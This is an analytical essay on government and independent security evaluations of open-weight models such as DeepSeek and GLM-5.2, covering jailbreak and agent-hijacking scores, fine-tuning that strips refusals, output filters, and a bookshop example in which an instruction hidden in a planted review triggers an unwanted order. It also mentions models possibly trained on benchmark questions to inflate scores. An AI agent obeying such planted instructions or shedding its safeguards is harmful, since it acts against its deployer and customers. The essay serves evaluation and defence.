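The main security findings in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek were about jailbreaks and agent hijacking. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science" and objects that it offers no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. NIST's announcement reports none, but the absence of spyware doesn't refute the findings about jailbreaks and hijacking. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the tests couldn't have shown what DeepSeek does with its customers' data.

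A better criticism of the evaluation is that all its Chinese models came from one developer. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from American companies. That can support a conclusion about DeepSeek, but Lutnick drew one about foreign AI in general. Two months later, Holistic AI gave MiniMax M2 the same perfect jailbreak score as Claude. That result is a reason not to judge every Chinese developer by DeepSeek, though one vendor's test doesn't prove that M2 is secure.

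CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 drew different complaints. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a discussion on the forum Hacker News in which critics said private benchmarks disadvantage open-weight models because the models' developers can't prepare for the tests. Others thought the model scored below its ability because of CAISI's agent software and token limits. Doolpa also connects the "hit piece" criticism to this evaluation, although Hartford was writing about the earlier one.

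CAISI (2026) answers the charge of choosing convenient tests by stating that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. If this is true, CAISI did not run more benchmarks and report only the nine on which DeepSeek did worst.

A set of benchmarks can favour American models even if nobody changes it afterwards, and CAISI doesn't link to a dated public list that would let outsiders verify the commitment. The reply also concerns only tests of ability, because the V4 Pro evaluation includes no jailbreak or hijacking results, so it doesn't answer criticism of the security findings from 2025.

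The critics are right that the private tests matter a great deal, as readers can check from the published scores. Across the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 72.1% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averages 76.9%, a gap of 4.8 points. Without the two benchmarks that use private questions, PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2, the gap shrinks to 1.4 points. These averages are only a rough guide because CAISI combines the scores in a more elaborate way.

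### Private tests and public ones

At least two things could explain why DeepSeek does worse on the private tests. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material that resembles the public benchmarks, which would inflate its public scores. Or the private tests may happen to measure skills at which American models are better. Outsiders would need to see the private questions to decide between these explanations.

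Security tests have the same problem, and Ubicloud's study warns that a high score on a public test may mean only that the model was trained on the questions. HijackEval and CAISI's two sets of safeguards questions are private, so Z.ai would have struggled to train GLM-5.2 to pass them. But nobody outside CAISI can repeat the tests, or check whether the prompts are realistic and the judge is accurate.

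Some developers may also have more access to a private test's questions than others. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. In principle, the companies could have kept the questions and used them to train later models. There is no evidence that they did, and doing so wouldn't affect a comparison between GLM and DeepSeek. But this objection is more serious than the one on Hacker News, because American developers can't prepare for a private test either unless the questions reach them.

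Publishers can make a private test easier to trust without revealing the prompts in use. Before testing, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the prompts, which lets others confirm later that the prompts haven't changed. They can release old prompts once they have written new ones. They can also let another institute run the test and publish its own results.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2

ExploitBench tests a model's cyber ability, not its resistance to attack. But because the benchmark is public, readers can learn a lot about the discrepancy between GLM-5.2's two scores.

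CAISI (2026) reported 21.4% in its own assessment, dated 8 July and released on 17 July. Its joint assessment with UK AISI followed six days later and gave 24%, or 24.4% according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark contains 41 software flaws, each with up to 16 flags, or milestones, for a model to capture, which makes 656 flags in total. The difference of 3 points is about 20 flags.

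Chance is one possible cause. CAISI gives a standard error of 0.9 points for its score. If the joint score had the same error and the two models were run independently, a difference of 3 points or more would occur only about 2% of the time. But that error may be too small. Anthropic says that the benchmark's standard procedure runs each version of the test three times, and CAISI's figure matches what one would get by treating every flag in three runs as a separate coin flip:

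$$\sqrt{\frac{0.214 \times 0.786}{41 \times 16 \times 3}} \approx 0.009$$

The same calculation reproduces the errors that CAISI gives for the three American models. But flags for the same flaw aren't independent, because a model that reaches an advanced milestone has usually passed the easier ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between flags, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and a difference of 3 points wouldn't be unusual. Both assessments used the same 41 flaws, which reduces the uncertainty again, so it isn't clear how likely it is that chance explains the difference.

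Different test settings are another possible cause of the gap. ExploitBench has an option called AutoNudge, which sends the model extra messages if it stops too early or is about to run out of turns. The blog post *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 flags out of 16 with AutoNudge and 9.55 without it, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. CAISI had the option on. UK AISI / CAISI don't say whether they did, but turning it off would probably have lowered GLM-5.2's score, and their joint score is higher than CAISI's, so AutoNudge probably doesn't explain the gap.

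The software that runs the test is a more likely explanation. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, a testing framework from UK AISI. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on CAISI's version, compared with the equivalent of 61.9% in the public result with AutoNudge. If the joint team used the original software, or an improved version of CAISI's, that might well have raised GLM-5.2's score by about 3 points. Neither institute has confirmed this, and the precision of the weights or how the model was hosted could also have affected the score.

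Kimi K3 beats GLM-5.2 with either of GLM-5.2's scores, but its lead changes. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 leads by 7.8 points. Comparing its score there with GLM-5.2's score from CAISI's earlier assessment gives a lead of 10.8 points, because GLM-5.2 scored 3 points lower in the earlier assessment.

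## What a ranking means when anyone can change the model

If a ranking passes every check and one open-weight model does resist jailbreaks better than another, the bookshop can use that result, because it chooses which weights its assistant runs on. Customers can type anything and strangers can plant reviews, but none of them can alter the model, so an attack success rate (ASR) based on prompts measures the kind of attack the shop faces.

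A policymaker who reads the same table usually wants to know how much harm someone could do with a downloaded copy. The owner of a copy can train it until it stops refusing harmful requests. CAISI warns in its GLM-5.2 report that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. It therefore calls its results "a lower bound" on how easily someone could misuse the model. If prompts succeed 10% of the time, a malicious owner can expect to succeed at least that often, and possibly close to 100% of the time.

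### What happens when someone removes the refusals

In early 2025, FAR.AI measured the effect of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) tested a DeepSeek model and three closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune through an online service. None of the four scored above 6% on StrongREJECT's scale of harmfulness before fine-tuning, and all scored above 80% afterwards.

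Those models are old now, and the DeepSeek one was a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's answers, not the full R1. A high score can also overstate the damage. One altered copy of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by counting an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each kind and reporting the most harmful result. Every model reached more than 74 out of 100 on StrongREJECT. Size offered no protection in a smaller trial of larger models, where Qwen3-32B reached 88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 93.

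Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had trained to resist tampering. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 12 points. But the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes such defences as brittle, and FAR.AI's *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) calls resistance to tampering an unsolved challenge.

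Defences may still stop a less determined attacker. When Hossain and colleagues used a much weaker form of one attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 56 to 7, but cut Llama-3-8B's only from 56 to 41. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this experiment scored at least 82.

### Whether the order survives

A ranking based on prompts would still help the policymaker if the models that resist prompts best were also the hardest to alter. So far, tampering seems to remove most of the differences between models. Before tampering, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 64 and its base version 31. Afterwards, every undefended model of 7 to 8 billion parameters had a worst score between 86 and 90, so the 33-point gap shrank to at most 4. The comparison is rough because these are not jailbreak scores and part of the original gap arose because the base model had difficulty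 following instructions.

Murphy and colleagues tested both jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning. R1 seemed somewhat less resistant to the prompts than the closed models, though the differences varied a lot with the jailbreak. All four models they fine-tuned then complied with most harmful requests.

Neither study compares Qwen with DeepSeek. Hossain and colleagues tested Qwen3, Llama and Mistral models but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot, while Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek model but no Qwen model. It is therefore unknown whether tampering would reverse the order of the two families. A large gap between them would be surprising because the other families' results were so close, but nobody can rule one out for the much bigger models at the top of the rankings.

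Differences that remain between models after tampering may have little to do with refusals. Tampered chat versions of Llama 3 usually scored as more harmful than tampered base versions, although both refused about equally often. The chat versions seemed to score higher because they wrote better answers.

### Why capability matters more to the policymaker

In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests, model A answered 20, all usefully, and model B answered 60, only 15 of them usefully. Suppose someone removes the refusals from both models, and the share of each model's answers that are useful stays the same. Model A, which refused more often, would then give a criminal 100 useful answers, and model B would give 25.

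A policymaker therefore learns more from tests of what a model can do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts both DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed models. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. On this measure, the two models are similarly concerning, even though CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to jailbreak and hijack.

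Murphy and colleagues recommend testing each model both before and after its developer adds safety measures, and assuming that a malicious owner will get the model's full abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place. This probably made little difference to the cyber results, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks on which CAISI counted refusals. It did refuse some sensitive biology questions, so a copy with those refusals removed could have answered more of them.

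#### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. SaferAI also judged the model to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks.

This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference. CAISI's requests stated a malicious purpose, whereas The Next Web describes SaferAI's biology tasks as "dual-use", meaning they also have legitimate uses. A model that has learned to refuse requests with a stated malicious purpose may not refuse a task that could come from a laboratory. CAISI's exploit-building tasks also stated no malicious purpose, and they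 produced the same result as SaferAI's.

#### GLM-5.3 and the limits of a delay

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Removing the model's refusals could therefore raise the success rate by at most 36 percentage points. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models. Those models presumably had filters as well as refusal training, so this comparison too may be between models with two layers of defence and a model with one.

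Z.ai had tried to reduce the risk before release. It held back the weights for two weeks and, Axios reported, set up a programme that limited early access to selected security partners. A developer can close such a programme or change its terms, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or make those people keep the safeguards.

### When the deployer changes the model

Honest companies also alter models, as the bookshop might by fine-tuning its assistant on its catalogue and past conversations with customers. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals with little loss of ability. After such training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35 out of 100 for harmfulness on average, compared with 85 after malicious tampering.

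The figure of 35 probably overstates the risk for an ordinary business. Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that did the most harm, whereas the shop would choose the settings that gave the best book recommendations. The shop might still weaken the safeguards without noticing, because testing the recommendations would not reveal the change.

The same uncertainty applies to distilled and compressed versions, since some of R1's distilled models resisted jailbreaks better than R1 and others worse. A fine-tuned Qwen may therefore be less secure than a fine-tuned DeepSeek, even if Qwen ranks higher in a published table and both are fine-tuned on the same data.

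The shop can check its own model fairly cheaply by sending the same 400 attack prompts to the original and to the altered version. Suppose 20 prompts succeed only on the altered version and five only on the original. The ASR has risen by less than 4 points, but the paired test gives

$$z = \frac{20-5}{\sqrt{20+5}} = 3$$

If the training had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, so the training has probably weakened the model's security. The shop would then have to decide whether better recommendations are worth the weaker security.

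### What a filter does to the gap

A deployer can also leave the weights alone and put a filter around them. If the filter stops a share $c$ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, then

$$\text{remaining ASR} = \text{base ASR} \times (1-c)$$

If two models have base attack success rates of 60% and 35%, a filter that stops 90% of successful attacks on each lowers the rates to 6% and 3.5%. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 2.5, but the first model still fails about 1.7 times as often as the second.

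But the filter may not work equally well on both models. In the table below, it always stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on the first model, while the share it stops on the second varies.

| Share stopped on the second model | First model's remaining ASR | Second model's remaining ASR |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 6% | 3.5% |
| 83% | 6% | 6% |
| 80% | 6% | 7% |
| 60% | 6% | 14% |

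Below about 83%, the model with the better published score becomes the worse choice.

A filter could change the order of the two models if they fail in different ways. The bookshop's filter blocks any reply that contains the murderer's name. One assistant, once jailbroken, tends to state the name, and the filter catches it. The other is jailbroken less often but tends to give hints, such as a remark about the character with the stethoscope, and the filter lets these through. The order could not change if the first assistant both named the murderer and gave hints more often than the second, and the filter caught each kind of failure at the same rate for both assistants.

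Real filters can be just as uneven. In PointGuard AI's tests of DeepSeek-R1, Azure's filters stopped about 87% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 3% of the malware requests that would have. A shop that assumed 90% for everything would greatly overestimate its protection against malware requests. A strict filter can also block acceptable answers. The bookshop's would block an honest answer about a different character with the same name as the murderer.

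### Choosing a model or adding protection

The ranking may matter fairly little to a business willing to add a good filter. In the example, the worse model with a filter has an ASR of 6%, while the better model without a filter has one of 35%. The business might do better to spend its time testing filters than choosing between Qwen and DeepSeek, especially if the published gap between them is only a few points and the business plans to fine-tune whichever it picks.

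The ranking matters much more to a business that adds no filters, because it faces the whole 25-point gap. It is unclear how many businesses do this, though CAISI treated it as the normal set-up for a company that hosts a model itself. A more resistant model also gives a company that uses filters some protection if it switches them off by mistake or they fail against a new kind of attack.

The model's own resistance also matters more when it works as an agent. A filter for dangerous text would not flag an order for twelve copies of a detective novel, because customers place orders every day. To prevent an instruction hidden in a planted review from triggering such an order, the shop needs a model that ignores the instruction, or a rule that the customer must confirm every purchase. The rule would work with either model, as long as the agent can't confirm the purchase itself.
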